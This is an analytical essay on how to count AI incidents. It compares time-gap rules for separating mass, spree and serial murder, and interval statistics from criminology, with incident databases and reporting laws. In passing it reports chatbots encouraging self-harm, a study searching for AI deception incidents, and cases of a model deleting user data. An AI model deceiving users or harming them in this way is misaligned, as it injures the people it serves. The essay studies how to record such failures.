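# Where one AI incident ends: time gaps in criminology and the counting of repeated AI failures

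## Harm events, incidents and reports: what is being counted

An AI incident is, roughly, an occasion on which an AI system harms someone. Several public databases collect these incidents, and the European Union, California and New York have passed laws that require some companies to report the most serious ones. Both involve counting incidents, which is hard because a software fault can harm everyone who encounters it, in much the same way, until someone notices and stops it. Whoever keeps the record has to decide whether to count that as one incident or many.

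In an invented example, a pharmacy chain puts a chat assistant on its website, and the assistant misplaces a decimal point when parents ask how much of a children's fever medicine to give. Sixty parents receive the wrong answer. Thirty-five ignore it, two ring a pharmacist who stops them in time, and twenty-three give the dose, and their children fall ill. Fourteen of those children fall ill between 2 and 4 March. The company switches the dosing feature off on 4 March, installs a repair, and switches the feature back on 27 April. The repair does not work, and nine more children fall ill in the next three days. Journalists, lawyers and a medicines regulator produce forty documents about the affair.

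The example contains twenty-three harm events and forty reports. A harm event is one harm to one party from one output or action of an AI system, and it is the smallest unit that can be counted. A report is one article, filing or notification about an incident. An incident is whatever unit a database or a law records, and it may include one harm event or many, so the number of incidents in the example depends on the rule chosen for counting them. An editor who opens a record for each child counts twenty-three incidents, while one who opens a record for each fault counts one. The count can also depend on time gaps. Fifty-four days passed without harm between March and April, so a rule that starts a new incident after thirty days without harm gives two incidents, and a rule that waits sixty days gives one.

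Reports are the easiest of these units to collect but the poorest measure of harm. *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents* (McGregor, 2020) introduced the AI Incident Database, a public archive of harms involving AI. At that time, incident number 3 already grouped eighteen reports on the two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX 8. The crashes were more than four months apart, so the entry also shows how long a single incident can be. McGregor treated the number of reports as a rough sign of public interest and expected that entry to grow to thousands of reports. According to *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), the database held 5,499 reports on 1,366 incidents by March 2026, or about four reports per incident.

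Some record-keepers state explicitly what they count. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) describes a catalogue of failures and attacks involving AI agents, which are systems that act through tools as well as answer questions. Its unit is the registry record, and a campaign that leaves many traces gets a single record. A percentage taken from the registry is therefore a percentage of records, and readers can't convert it into a share of the people harmed.

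### Two definitions of an AI incident

The AI Incident Database counts as an incident any "alleged harm or near harm event" that involves an AI system, whether the harm is to people, their property or the natural world. The harm need only be alleged because the editors collect public claims and do not rule on them. Atherton and McGregor (2026), in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, add a practical test of involvement, which is whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the system. They say a record should contain a specific event or a "traceable episode", meaning a run of harm events that the editors treat as continuous. They set no maximum length for an episode.

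The other widely used definition comes from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body that runs its own incident monitor. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* defines an AI incident as "an event, circumstance or series of events" in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to one of four kinds of harm: injury to people's health; disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of human rights or of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights; and harm to property, communities or the environment.

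That list defines harm fairly exactly but doesn't specify where an incident begins or ends. In the pharmacy example, each overdose is an event. The March overdoses are a series of events, and so are the March and April overdoses together. One could even call the assistant, with its broken dosing feature, a circumstance. All of these readings fit the wording, but they give different totals. The OECD's *Defining AI incidents and related terms* states that it aims to let jurisdictions decide which incidents and hazards to address. But a jurisdiction that has chosen which harms to address still has to decide where one series of events ends.

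*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) lists as unsolved the questions of when a single incident begins and ends and whether repeats of one failure count once or many times. For now, each study decides for itself. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) counts each harmful event or continuing episode as one incident and treats later lawsuits and investigations as part of it. On that basis, it finds 9,001 incidents in three databases between January 2016 and September 2026. A stricter or looser reading of "episode" would give a different total from the same records.

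A second distinction is between harm that has happened and harm that might. The OECD uses the word "hazard" for an event or circumstance in which an AI system could plausibly lead to an incident. The AI Incident Database has a similar category, the "issue", for harm that has "yet to occur or be detected". McGregor, Paeth and Lam (2022) proposed it in *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* because reports were accumulating that described a danger but no victim. For instance, they had at least nine reports of facial recognition at Israeli checkpoints, but no known case in which the system had misidentified a Palestinian. Without a known harm, the reports could not yet be added as incidents, but they could be added as issues. Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, planned to align the term with the OECD's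 "hazard", though the editors' guide of October 2026 still uses "issue". The two words mean nearly the same thing, so "hazard" can serve for both.

If an engineer at the pharmacy chain had spotted the misplaced decimal point in February, before any parent used the assistant, the error would have been a hazard. The definitions differ on the two parents whom the pharmacist stopped. Atherton and McGregor count a near harm as an incident if something outside the system prevented the injury, and a pharmacist on the telephone would seem to qualify. Under the OECD's definition, those two calls are at most a hazard because nobody was harmed. An editor who opens one record per family would therefore have twenty-five incidents under Atherton and McGregor's definition and twenty-three under the OECD's. The thirty-five parents who ignored the advice would probably fall outside Atherton and McGregor's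 count, since they usually treat a wrong answer that nobody relies on as an issue or an ordinary product error.

### What the boundary is for

Choosing a unit is harder because people want the count for different reasons. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, list the policy goal among seven dimensions along which such systems differ. In the OECD's proposal, *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025) want a single form to help people learn from failures elsewhere, support international monitoring, and serve as a basis for both voluntary and compulsory reporting. A single form may serve all these purposes, but it is less clear that a single unit can.

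The natural way to measure whether a kind of AI system is becoming more dangerous is to count harm events and divide by exposure, the number of occasions on which the system could have caused the harm. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) shows the problem with counting incidents instead. It examines how often chatbots encouraged suicidal thoughts or self-harm among US users, or failed to discourage them, in 2024 and in 2025. A language model searched the AI Incident Database and found two matching incidents for 2024, each about one suicide, and twelve for 2025, which together represented between 10,014 and 110,025 harms. Almost all of that range came from two composite narratives, entries that describe a pattern of many harm events instead of a single one.

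So the count of incidents rose sixfold while the count of harms within them rose at least five-thousandfold, and neither figure is believable as a trend. Mengesha and colleagues then made a separate estimate from usage figures, most of them for OpenAI's ChatGPT. They estimated that about 2.4 million of roughly 4 million conversations in which users sought support about suicide or self-harm were harmful in 2024, and about 4 million of roughly 12 million in 2025. The number of harmful conversations grew, but their share fell from about 60 per cent to a third. The estimate assumes that other companies' chatbots and their users resemble ChatGPT and its users, and Mengesha and colleagues claim only medium confidence in it. Even so, it measures how much harm occurred and how often, which a rise from two incidents to twelve does not. For the pharmacy, the equivalent rate would be twenty-three overdoses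 divided by the number of times parents asked about a dose.

People who want to learn from causes need a coarser unit of counting. McGregor founded the database so that companies would stop repeating each other's mistakes, following the model of aviation, where investigators have archived accidents for decades. A product manager planning a video service for children should be able to look up the time YouTube Kids recommended unsuitable videos and write requirements accordingly. For such a reader, the second child with an overdose adds little to the first, and twenty-three near-identical entries would get in the way. This reader wants one record per root cause, which is the defect or decision without which the harm events would not have occurred.

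*Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) largely follows this logic. The project gathered 199 incidents involving AI agents, sorted them by setting and root cause into 38 classes, and kept the one or two best-documented incidents from each class, 56 in all, for closer study. This loses nothing for understanding how agents fail, but the 56 can't be used to measure how often they fail, because a class with thirty known incidents is reduced to one or two, much like a class with only one. Repetition can also be useful to an engineer. The nine overdoses in April have the same cause as the fourteen in March, but they also show that the repair failed, and a record that merges all twenty-three needs to include that fact.

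The remaining purpose is legal. A reportable event is an incident that someone must report to an authority under a law or rule. Such a duty needs a threshold of harm and a defined start to the reporting period. Under the EU's AI Act, the company then has between two and fifteen days to report, depending on the harm. The choice of unit can determine whether the duty exists at all. If the threshold applies to each harm event separately, every one may fall below it, however many there are.

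In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) tested a set of escalation criteria, which are rules for deciding when an incident needs an international response, on ten incidents and scenarios. One case was the sexual deepfakes that users made with the chatbot Grok without the consent of the people shown, at a peak of about 6,700 images an hour. A single image might score two or three on a five-point severity scale, but the images together reach four or five. Gomez and colleagues conclude that existing AI laws mostly assess incidents one at a time and so miss harm that accumulates. They favour assessing incidents with a shared root cause as a cluster.

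But merging has a drawback for a regulator. If the pharmacy chain notifies the authority in March, and the law treats everything that follows from the same fault as the same incident, the company might not have to notify the authority again in April, just when the authority would most want to hear from it. A regulator could reasonably want to count two incidents here, while the engineer wants to count one and the trend analyst wants to count twenty-three harm events.

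### A rule from the study of murder

Criminologists have faced a similar counting problem with people who kill repeatedly, and they sorted the cases partly by time. Mass murder means killing several people in one event. Spree murder means killing several people in different places without a cooling-off period, which is a break between killings. Serial murder means killing several people in separate events with a cooling-off period between them. An abstract in the US government's criminal justice library, NCJRS (2001), puts the line between spree and serial murder at thirty days. However, most of the participants in a symposium the FBI hosted in 2005 wanted to drop the spree category.

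Stated without reference to murder, the underlying rule is to put the harms in date order and start a new group whenever the gap between consecutive harms reaches a chosen threshold. It is a fair candidate for AI incidents, mostly for practical reasons. It needs only dates, which are usually easier to find than causes. The causes of AI failures are often obscure to outsiders, and Paeth and colleagues note that reports of accidents involving the same model of automated car frequently contain no technical detail that would distinguish one failure from another. The rule is also mechanical, so two editors with the same dates and threshold will reach the same count, and a computer can easily apply it to a million harm events.

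A cooling-off period is supposed to indicate something about a killer's state of mind, but a pause in an AI system's errors need not indicate anything similar. The pharmacy's assistant caused no harm for fifty-four days because somebody had switched the feature off. Start and end dates can also be unclear. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, officials wrongly accused families of fraud partly on the strength of a discriminatory algorithm, and Paeth and colleagues find it unclear when the algorithm entered the process or when the harm to the families ended. Gomez and colleagues describe "standing conditions", such as the psychological effects of chatbots across a large population, which have no distinct beginning and never pause, so a rule that separates incidents at pauses cannot divide them.

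No AI incident database, law or paper appears to have adopted the spree and serial labels. Atherton and McGregor have terms for repeated harm, including the variant (a further incident with the same system and a similar cause and harm) and the campaign, but none depends on the length of a pause. Sidhu and colleagues compare definitions from three databases and three laws, and none of those makes such a division either. Criminologists who have studied AI have classified crimes by criteria other than timing. *A Criminology of Machines* (2025) takes up a scheme based on the system's role, which separates crimes with AI, crimes against AI and crimes by AI.

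The closest existing practice to a time rule is a step in *Scheming in the wild* (2026), which searches public posts online for incidents of AI deception. Its software sometimes merged unrelated complaints about the same product, such as separate cases in which Anthropic's model Claude deleted a user's data, so reviewers checked every group of three or more posts by hand. They kept posts together if the dates fell within a few days of each other and the product, action and details matched. They treated a total span of more than sixty days as a sign that the software had joined different incidents. The reviewers used dates alongside other evidence, and the resulting groups are not called sprees or series. Comparing murder categories with AI incidents therefore tests a type of rule rather than describing existing practice. The comparison is about how to count incidents and does not imply that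 AI systems resemble murderers.

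## How time gaps separate mass, spree and serial murder

The criminologists' time rule splits a dated list of one offender's killings into separate events wherever the gap between consecutive killings is longer than a threshold, τ. The number of events is therefore one more than the number of gaps longer than τ.

The three labels depend on this count and on where the killings happened. Two or more events make a serial murder. A single event is a mass murder if it happens in one place and a spree murder if it happens in several. On 28 April 1996, in Australia, Martin Bryant killed the two owners of a guesthouse, drove to a crowded café at Port Arthur, shot twenty people dead there in about fifteen seconds, and went on shooting in the car park, along the road and back at the guesthouse. Thirty-five people died. Safarik and Ramsland (2019) report in *Spree Killers* that some criminologists call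 Bryant a mass murderer and others a spree killer, and they think he qualifies as both. The disagreement seems to be about how far apart two places have to be, so no sensible choice of τ would settle it.

### Gap rules and span rules

The thirty-day line between spree and serial murder applies to the total time from the first killing to the last, not to the gap between one killing and the next. In *Mass Murder in the United States*, Holmes and Holmes (2001) define spree murder as the killing of three or more people, usually within thirty days and typically in the course of another felony such as robbery. They define serial murder as the killing of three or more people over more than thirty days, with a significant cooling-off period between the murders.

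Suppose someone kills on days 0, 20 and 40. Each gap is twenty days, so a thirty-day gap rule puts all three killings in one event. The total span of forty days is too long for a spree under the Holmes and Holmes definition. The killings count as serial murder only if twenty days is a "significant" cooling-off period, and Holmes and Holmes don't set a minimum.

If both rules use the same number of days, any killings that count as one event under the span rule also count as one under the gap rule. Killings that all fall within thirty days, for example, cannot have a gap of more than thirty days between them. The reverse does not hold, because under a gap rule *n* killings can stretch over (*n* − 1) × τ days and still form one event. With a thirty-day threshold, that limit rises from sixty days for three killings to 270 for ten.

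Police often learn of further victims after an arrest, and how this changes the classification also depends on the rule. If they know of killings on days 0 and 50, a thirty-day gap rule gives two events, which makes the case a serial murder. If they then find that the same person also killed on day 25, the two events merge into one and the case becomes a spree. Under a span rule, a new victim can lengthen the span but never shorten it, so a spree can become a serial murder but not the reverse.

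The choice between the rules could matter even more for software faults, because a fault can keep causing harm at a steady rate until someone repairs it. If the pharmacy's assistant had harmed one child every ten days from day 0 to day 360, a thirty-day gap rule would give one incident lasting nearly a year, while a rule that allowed no incident to span more than thirty days would give ten.

Criminologists haven't always distinguished between the two rules. Homant and Kennedy (2014) cited Holmes and Holmes's thirty days when discussing how long a cooling-off period must be, as though it were a minimum gap. Open Oregon's open textbook *Mass Murder* presents it as a maximum span for the killings, with time allowed between some of them.

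### Thresholds from zero to years

Writers on murder described repetition over time well before anyone attached a number to it. *A Rose by Any Other Name* (2021), a review of definitions of serial murder, quotes Brophy, who in a 1966 book called "repetition at intervals of time" the essential character of the crime. In 1975 the psychiatrist Donald Lunde described serial murder as taking place over months or occasionally years, and mass murder as a single episode.

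The idea of a cooling-off period seems to have come from the FBI's Behavioral Science Unit, whose agents interviewed repeat killers in prison. In the early 1980s they defined serial murder as three or more killings in three or more places, in separate events with a cooling-off period between them. According to *Spree Killers*, they didn't define the period's length, which could be a few days or several years. The FBI later added spree murder for cases that looked like a mixture of mass and serial murder. A spree had two or more victims and two or more locations, but it was a single event and so had no cooling-off period.

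The first number for the gap between killings appeared in 1986, when the FBI profiler Robert Ressler and colleagues wrote of breaks "as minimal as two days to weeks or months". The criminologist Candice Skrapec later traced the cooling-off period to that passage. Read as a gap rule, the passage would put τ a little under two days. In 1988 the US Bureau of Justice Statistics described spree killings as happening at two or more locations "with almost no time break between murders", which puts τ close to zero. But in the same year Ressler, with Ann Burgess and John Douglas, described seven weeks of killing by Christopher Wilder as a single murder event.

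A two-day minimum for a cooling-off period is compatible with a seven-week event, as long as none of the pauses in the event counts as cooling off. But a reader cannot tell from the dates alone which pauses count. The *Crime Classification Manual*, which Douglas, Ressler and two co-authors first published in 1992 to standardise the FBI's terms, made this difficulty plainer. It required an "emotional" cooling-off period for serial murder and allowed a spree's single event to be short or long.

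Later authors did not agree on how long the cooling-off period must be. *A Rose by Any Other Name* finds periods in the literature ranging from virtually nothing to hours, days, weeks, months and years, along with definitions that require only "a period of time". Two experts can therefore agree on every date in a case and still classify it differently.

### Cases that experts label differently

Andrew Cunanan killed five people in the United States in 1997, the last of them the fashion designer Gianni Versace. The Los Angeles Times, in *Cunanan Doesn't Fit Serial Killer Mold* (1997), listed the killings under 29 April, 3 May, 4 May, 9 May and 15 July. The gaps are 4, 1, 5 and 67 days, and the series spans 77 days.

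| Rule | Grouping of the five killings | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Two-day gap threshold | 29 April; 3 and 4 May; 9 May; 15 July | Serial (four events) |
| Thirty-day gap threshold | 29 April to 9 May; 15 July | Serial (two events) |
| Ninety-day gap threshold | 29 April to 15 July | Spree (one event) |
| Thirty-day total span | Seventy-seven days, so too long for a spree | Serial, if the long pause was a cooling-off period |

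The dates are also uncertain. The first is the day the police found Jeffrey Trail's body, but a neighbour had heard shouting and scuffling in the flat two nights earlier. An error of a day or two could change the grouping under the two-day threshold, but not under the other thresholds.

Experts at the time relied on more than dates to classify Cunanan. FBI analysts hoped the right category would help them predict what he would do next. They theorised that he was a serial killer, because spree killers strike in rapid succession while serial killers can wait weeks or months. Time's *Tagged for Murder* cites other experts who preferred "spree killer" because a serial killer usually returns to a normal routine between killings. Crime Library's *Andrew Cunanan* quotes the forensic psychiatrist Helen Morrison, who thought Cunanan fitted none of the three categories and was a new type of murderer.

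The disagreement is largely about how to describe the sixty-seven days. Cunanan apparently spent most of them in a cheap hotel in Miami Beach, paying cash under a false name, and went out to shop and to pawn a victim's coins. That could be called a return to ordinary life, or hiding, since the FBI had put Cunanan on its most-wanted list by then. The pause is equally long under either description, so its length can't settle the disagreement.

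The police knew who Wilder was and several times reached a motel or restaurant within hours of his leaving it. Crime Library reports that investigators at the time judged him a classic serial killer, whereas many criminologists have since classified him as a spree killer. His seven weeks of killings lasted too long to be a spree under a rule that limits the whole series to thirty days. A rule that limits only the gaps between killings to thirty days would count them as one event unless a single gap was longer than that.

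Charles Starkweather has had at least three labels. James Reinhardt, a criminologist who studied him in the late 1950s, called his murders "chain-killing", a term that did not catch on. Douglas counts both Starkweather and Cunanan as spree killers, while the sociologist Jack Levin calls Starkweather a mass murderer and Cunanan a serial killer. Safarik and Ramsland use "spree killer" even more broadly, giving as an example Herbert Mullin, who killed thirteen people in four months.

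The best-known dispute concerns John Muhammad and Lee Malvo, who shot thirteen people around Washington, D.C., over three weeks in 2002, killing ten. Open Oregon uses them as its example of spree murder, but the FBI monograph *Serial Murder, Multi-disciplinary Perspectives for Investigators* (Morton and Hilts) uses them to illustrate serial murder committed for anger and thrills.

### The FBI symposium of 2005

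That monograph came out of a five-day meeting in San Antonio, Texas, which began on 29 August 2005. The FBI invited detectives, psychologists, academics, judges, lawyers and journalists, and 135 people from ten countries attended. One aim of the meeting was to replace the many definitions of serial murder with a single one, chiefly for police use. The FBI published the results in 2008.

The attendees discussed spree murder at length. The category depended entirely on how a cooling-off period was defined. Morton and Hilts report that a majority wanted to drop spree murder as a separate category because the cooling-off period is confusing and "creates arbitrary guidelines". They add that the label has no "real benefit" for law enforcement. They worked from notes of the sessions and do not say how large the majority was.

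The symposium's new definition of serial murder is the unlawful killing of two or more victims by the same offender or offenders "in separate events". The attendees rejected the cooling-off period as the boundary between serial and spree murder, but the discussion groups agreed that the events should happen at different times and that the time between murders separates serial murder from mass murder. The attendees did not define a separate event or say how much time must pass before a second one can begin.

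This makes the old spree cases hard to classify. Suppose someone kills two people in a house, drives for twenty minutes and kills a third person in a shop. If the drive separates two events, this is now a serial murder, though that label seems a poor fit for something that took half an hour. If the drive doesn't separate them, the case is still hard to classify, because the third edition of the profilers' handbook, *Crime Classification Manual* (Douglas, Burgess and colleagues, 2013), defines double, triple and mass murder as killings at one location, and these killings happened at two.

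Like the symposium, that edition calls both "spree murder" and the "cooling off" period historical terms, but its entry for spree murder gives a more usable test than the earlier ones. The length of time does not matter as long as each crime runs into the next, "separated only by distance and travel time". On this test, a ten-hour drive between two killings would not end the spree, but ten hours at home might. Someone must still judge what the offender was doing between the killings, so the test cannot be applied to a list of dates alone.

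### Victim minimums and the 1998 federal definition

The symposium also had to choose a minimum number of victims, which had ranged from two to ten in earlier definitions. Academics wanted a fixed number so that every study would include the same kind of case, while investigators wanted a low one so that they could commit people and money to a possible series early. The psychiatrist Park Dietz had already written in 1985 that a minimum of ten was good for studying an extreme and fairly uniform group of killers but too high for alerting the police to a series in progress.

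The attendees settled on a minimum of two murders, which suits investigators. *A Rose by Any Other Name* defends that choice by arguing that so few people kill twice on separate occasions that a second murder is already a strong sign of more to come, and that more people would die if investigators waited for a third or fourth. Homant and Kennedy prefer three because three killings are enough to show a pattern. They concede that someone who has killed only once may already be a serial killer psychologically, so for them the threshold mainly gives researchers more confidence that a case belongs in the sample.

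In the Protection of Children from Sexual Predators Act of 1998, Congress defined "serial killings" as three or more killings, at least one of them in the United States, with common characteristics that suggest a "reasonable possibility" that the same person or people committed them. The definition doesn't require a cooling-off period or set any other condition about time. Morton and Hilts explain that Congress wanted to establish when the FBI could help local police, not to define serial murder in general.

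Leaving time out makes sense for that purpose. The FBI is trying to work out whether several unsolved killings, perhaps in different states, are the work of one offender. Similar victims or methods help answer that question, but the length of the pauses between killings is of little use. A gap rule doesn't help at this stage because it applies to killings already attributed to the same offender, which is the link investigators are still trying to establish. *A Rose by Any Other Name* makes the same point, noting that the cooling-off period becomes clear only after the police have identified the murderer and linked the crimes, and that it may mislead them before then.

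The law's test is for linking cases, which someone has to do before the gap rule can divide them. Linking is often easier with AI systems because the victims usually know whose product they were using, but two harms from one product can still have different causes.

### Does anyone cool off?

The symposium criticized the cooling-off period as vague, which a more precise number could in principle fix. *A Rose by Any Other Name* raises the deeper objection that the concept did not come from research. The concept's originators introduced it to distinguish serial from spree murder, and later authors repeated it for three decades without checking whether killers do cool off. *Statistical study of time intervals between murders for serial killers* (Yaksic, Simkin and Roychowdhury, 2018) measured 2,837 intervals and found a smooth distribution.

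An outsider also cannot observe cooling off. Someone who returns to work and family for thirty days may seem to have put the killing behind him while he is planning the next one. David Berkowitz went back to the scenes of his crimes to relive them. Dennis Rader killed ten people in Kansas between 1974 and 1991 and did not kill again before his arrest in 2005, but he told the police that he had used solitary sexual activity as a substitute for killing, so it is hard to say whether he spent those fourteen years cooled off.

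Yaksic and Aamodt (2015) point out in *Serial Murder* that the time between offences can also depend on witnesses, police pressure and luck, so a pause may have nothing to do with the killer's state of mind. A killer who would have struck again the next day may have to wait a month because newspaper reports have frightened potential victims into staying indoors. They also object that "cooling off" implies a heating up beforehand, as if serial murder released built-up tension. That idea fits badly with the common view of serial killers as cold and calculating.

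Skrapec also objects to any fixed number for the length of the gap. If the cooling-off period is a kind of recovery time during which the killer cannot kill again, it should vary between killers and even within one killer's series, depending on mood and circumstances. Ted Bundy killed two victims on one day and at other times left much longer breaks. A gap rule can handle this by counting the two killings on one day as one event in a longer series, but it cannot show that Bundy was in a different state of mind during the longer breaks.

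The forensic writer Brent Turvey has tried to save the concept by defining it more carefully. He uses "cooling-off interval" to mean the time the offender needs to detach himself from the killing and return to his non-criminal life. This is only part of the time between two murders. Once it is over, the offender may stay dormant for years or look for a victim the next day. Turvey's definition is clearer than the older ones, but it makes the dates of the murders even less useful, because the length of the gap between them doesn't show whether the offender detached himself.

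*A Rose by Any Other Name* proposes replacing "cooling-off period" with "non-offending period", which assumes nothing about what the killer was doing or feeling. Yaksic and Aamodt cite a similar proposal by Osborne and Salfati to use plain time intervals instead. Either change would make the criterion observable, at least once the police have linked and dated the murders. But the review sets no minimum length for a non-offending period, and under its proposal, killings without one would still count as spree or mass murders, so the problem of choosing τ remains.

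### The case for keeping the spree category

Mark Safarik, a retired FBI agent whom the 2008 monograph lists as a contributor, is among those who want the spree category back. He and the forensic psychologist Katherine Ramsland dispute the claim that the category is useless to the police. *A Practical Classification for Spree Killers* (Safarik and Ramsland, 2019), a conference abstract, covers 112 incidents involving 134 killers in 26 countries. They define a spree as the killing of at least three people at two or more locations within a short time, after an incident that sets the killer off.

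Safarik and Ramsland sorted the killers into six categories by behaviour and motive. Some sprees are random, and some end too quickly for the police to do anything. But many killers have a grudge or a mission that points to particular targets, and some take several days to work through them. Christopher Dorner, one of their examples, left a trail that could have guided the police to future targets. Safarik and Ramsland conclude that 46 of the 112 incidents, or 41 per cent, belong to two categories for which the police can form a workable strategy to identify and warn likely targets. Their book extends the collection to 359 cases and 419 killers.

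The 41 per cent is a share of the cases they chose to collect, and it counts incidents in which a strategy was possible in principle. It doesn't show that any strategy worked, or that the police needed the word "spree" to think of one. Still, it is evidence against the symposium's claim that the category has no real benefit, and it has a plausible explanation. Douglas has observed that the police usually learn a spree killer's name while the killings are still going on, whereas a serial killer tends to remain unknown until the arrest. In the hunts for both Cunanan and Wilder, the police knew early on whom they were looking for, and their problem was to find him before he killed again.

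Two other studies offer conflicting evidence on whether spree killers are a distinct group. *Starkweather Syndrome*, a study of criminal histories, found that spree murderers committed significantly more rapes, robberies, kidnappings and other crimes during their final homicide event than other murderers did. It also found that they had more earlier convictions for robbery and child molestation, though the two groups' records otherwise differed less. The definition of spree murder may partly explain the higher number of crimes during the final event, because an event that moves between places gives the offender more time and opportunity to commit other crimes.

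Yaksic (2019), in *Moving past sporadic eruptions, discursive killing, and running amok*, compared 56 rapid-sequence killers, his term for spree killers, with 60 serial murderers in the United States between 2014 and 2018. Both groups often used a single method, did not travel far, killed similar numbers of people and acted mainly out of domestic anger. Yaksic argues that the two types are converging and that one may eventually absorb the other. He also found that as one group became more common, the other became rarer. That could be a real change in behaviour, but the same pattern would appear if researchers had begun to label borderline cases differently.

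Yaksic's comparison weakens the idea that spree and serial killers are different kinds of people. It weakens Safarik and Ramsland's argument much less, because that argument is about what the police can do while the killings are going on. Two killers with the same motives and methods may still call for different responses if one is working through a known list of targets this week and the other is unidentified and may not strike again for a year. The response depends on whether there is a triggering incident, a known suspect and predictable targets. A short gap between killings often accompanies these features, but Safarik and Ramsland give no number of days that could replace them.

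## Whether the intervals between killings show a natural break

A threshold for the cooling-off period would be less arbitrary if it matched a break in the data. Suppose spree killers usually strike again within a few days and serial killers usually wait several months. A chart of the intervals between killings would have two humps, with a dip around three or four weeks. That dip would be the natural place to put τ, and the exact value would matter little, since moving τ from twenty days to thirty would affect only the few intervals in between.

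### 2,837 intervals

Yaksic and colleagues looked for a natural break in the intervals between killings, using a database of most known American serial killers. The database follows the FBI's two-victim definition, so it includes people others would call spree killers. They kept only offenders who always killed alone and whose murders all have exact dates. They treated an offender's killings on the same date as one event and dropped anyone who killed on only one date. This left 1,012 killers and 2,837 intervals, which range from one day to more than 46 years.

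The researchers used logarithmic bins, each twice as wide as the one before, because with bins of equal width, most of those at the long end would be empty. The table below gives their counts, with the four shortest bins combined, and adds a last column showing how many events the 1,012 killers would have if τ were set at the top of each bin. That number is 1,012 plus the number of intervals longer than τ.

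| Interval (days) | Number of intervals | Events if τ is the top of the bin |
|---|---|---|
| 1–8 (four bins) | 475 | 3,374 |
| 9–16 | 275 | 3,099 |
| 17–32 | 321 | 2,778 |
| 33–64 | 290 | 2,488 |
| 65–128 | 284 | 2,204 |
| 129–256 | 286 | 1,918 |
| 257–512 | 264 | 1,654 |
| 513–1,024 | 196 | 1,458 |
| 1,025–2,048 | 192 | 1,266 |
| 2,049–4,096 | 140 | 1,126 |
| Over 4,096 | 114 | – |

The counts show no dip near thirty days. About 38 per cent of the intervals are 32 days or shorter, and the bin from 17 to 32 days is the fullest, so a thirty-day cutoff falls where intervals are most common. No other τ gives a stable count either. As τ doubles from 16 to 32, 64 and 128 days, the number of intervals longer than τ falls from 2,087 to 1,766, 1,476 and 1,192. Each doubling removes about a tenth of the events. A wide dip would keep the last column almost level for a row or two.

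Between 10 and 10,000 days, the intervals roughly follow a power law, which means that whenever the length of an interval doubles, its frequency falls by the same factor, in this case about 2.2. An interval of exactly 200 days is about 2.2 times rarer than one of exactly 100 days, and an interval of 2,000 days is about 2.2 times rarer than one of 1,000. The share of intervals that last *n* days is about 0.4 × *n*^−1.16. A curve like this has no typical interval and no point that separates short intervals from long ones. Yaksic and colleagues found only one distinctive point, at about 10,000 days, or 27 years, where the human lifespan limits how long an interval can be.

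The lack of a typical interval helps explain why averages vary so much between studies. *Re-Conceptualizing "Cooling-Off Periods" in Serial Homicide* (Osborne and Salfati, 2015) found a median of 34.5 days for 90 intervals in 16 series. The median in the larger sample is more than 64 days, but it is just over a month among the 34 killers in that sample with at least ten killing dates, so the figure depends heavily on who is included. Means are even less stable because a few very long gaps dominate them. *Theoretical Analysis of the Biological Basis for Serial Killers' Cooling-Off Periods* (Dilly, 2021) calculated a mean of 63.57 days for Gary Ridgway, which fell to 12.85 days when five outlying gaps were removed.

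### Power law or lognormal

Two of the three researchers, Simkin and Roychowdhury, had already reported a power law from far fewer killings in *Stochastic modeling of a serial killer* (2012). They studied Andrei Chikatilo, who murdered 53 people in twelve years at intervals of 3 to 986 days. Their model, adapted from their work on epileptic seizures, assumes that the number of neurons firing in the killer's brain drifts up and down at random, and that he kills after it has stayed above a threshold for a day. The times between a random walk's returns to a given level follow a power law with an exponent of 1.5, and the exponent for Chikatilo's intervals was 1.4.

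The statistician Cosma Shalizi criticised the paper in a blog post, *Can't seem to face up to the facts* (2012). He argued that sorting the intervals into bins throws information away, and fitted curves to the individual intervals instead. A lognormal curve fitted much better than a power law. In a lognormal distribution, the logarithms of the intervals follow a bell curve, so intervals much shorter or much longer than the typical length are rarer. Shalizi calculated that Chikatilo's intervals were about 33,000 times more likely under the best lognormal than under the best power law. If the power law were true, the lognormal would come out this far ahead by chance no more than 0.4 per cent of the time.

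Yaksic and colleagues replied in an appendix to the larger study. They agreed that a lognormal seems to fit the whole range of intervals better, but said they claim a power law only for the longer ones. They also argued that a cut-off can make a power law look lognormal. To show this, they generated 2,000 random numbers from a power law and discarded the smallest and largest. A lognormal fitted the remaining 970 better than a power law did. A human lifetime cuts off the longest intervals between murders in much the same way.

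This shows that the better lognormal fit could be misleading, but not that the murder intervals come from a power law. Shalizi's doubts also have some general support. Language Log's *One law to rule them all?* describes a survey Shalizi co-wrote, which found that many supposed power laws were lognormal or another long-tailed curve.

The choice of τ doesn't depend on whether the lognormal or the power law is right. With logarithmic bins, a lognormal has a single hump and this power law declines steadily, so neither has a dip between two humps. If the lognormal is right, there is a typical interval, but it would be a poor threshold because so many intervals lie close to it on either side.

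### Bursts and pauses in one killer's series

Yaksic and colleagues use the case of Charles Cullen, a nurse who murdered patients, to show that a time limit can put the same person in two categories of killer. Cullen killed on 31 May, 9 June and 24 June 1996. Three killings in 24 days make him a spree killer under Holmes and Holmes's thirty-day definition. Between 10 July 1996 and 22 June 2001 he killed five more people, with at least 200 days between killings, which makes him a serial killer under the same definition.

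The two phases are less separate than this suggests. If the first of the five later killings was on 10 July, as the dates imply, it came sixteen days after the June killing. A rule that limits the total span to thirty days would exclude the July killing from the spree, but a rule that limits each gap to thirty days would include it. Under the gap rule, the killings of summer 1996 can count as one event and the later ones as separate events, as with Ted Bundy's series.

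Schlesinger, Ramirez and colleagues (2017), in *Rapid-Sequence Serial Sexual Homicides*, divided 44 serial sexual murderers by whether they waited more than fourteen days between killings. Twenty-five always did, six never did, and thirteen sometimes did. They described the last two groups, nineteen murderers in total, as a previously unidentified subgroup.

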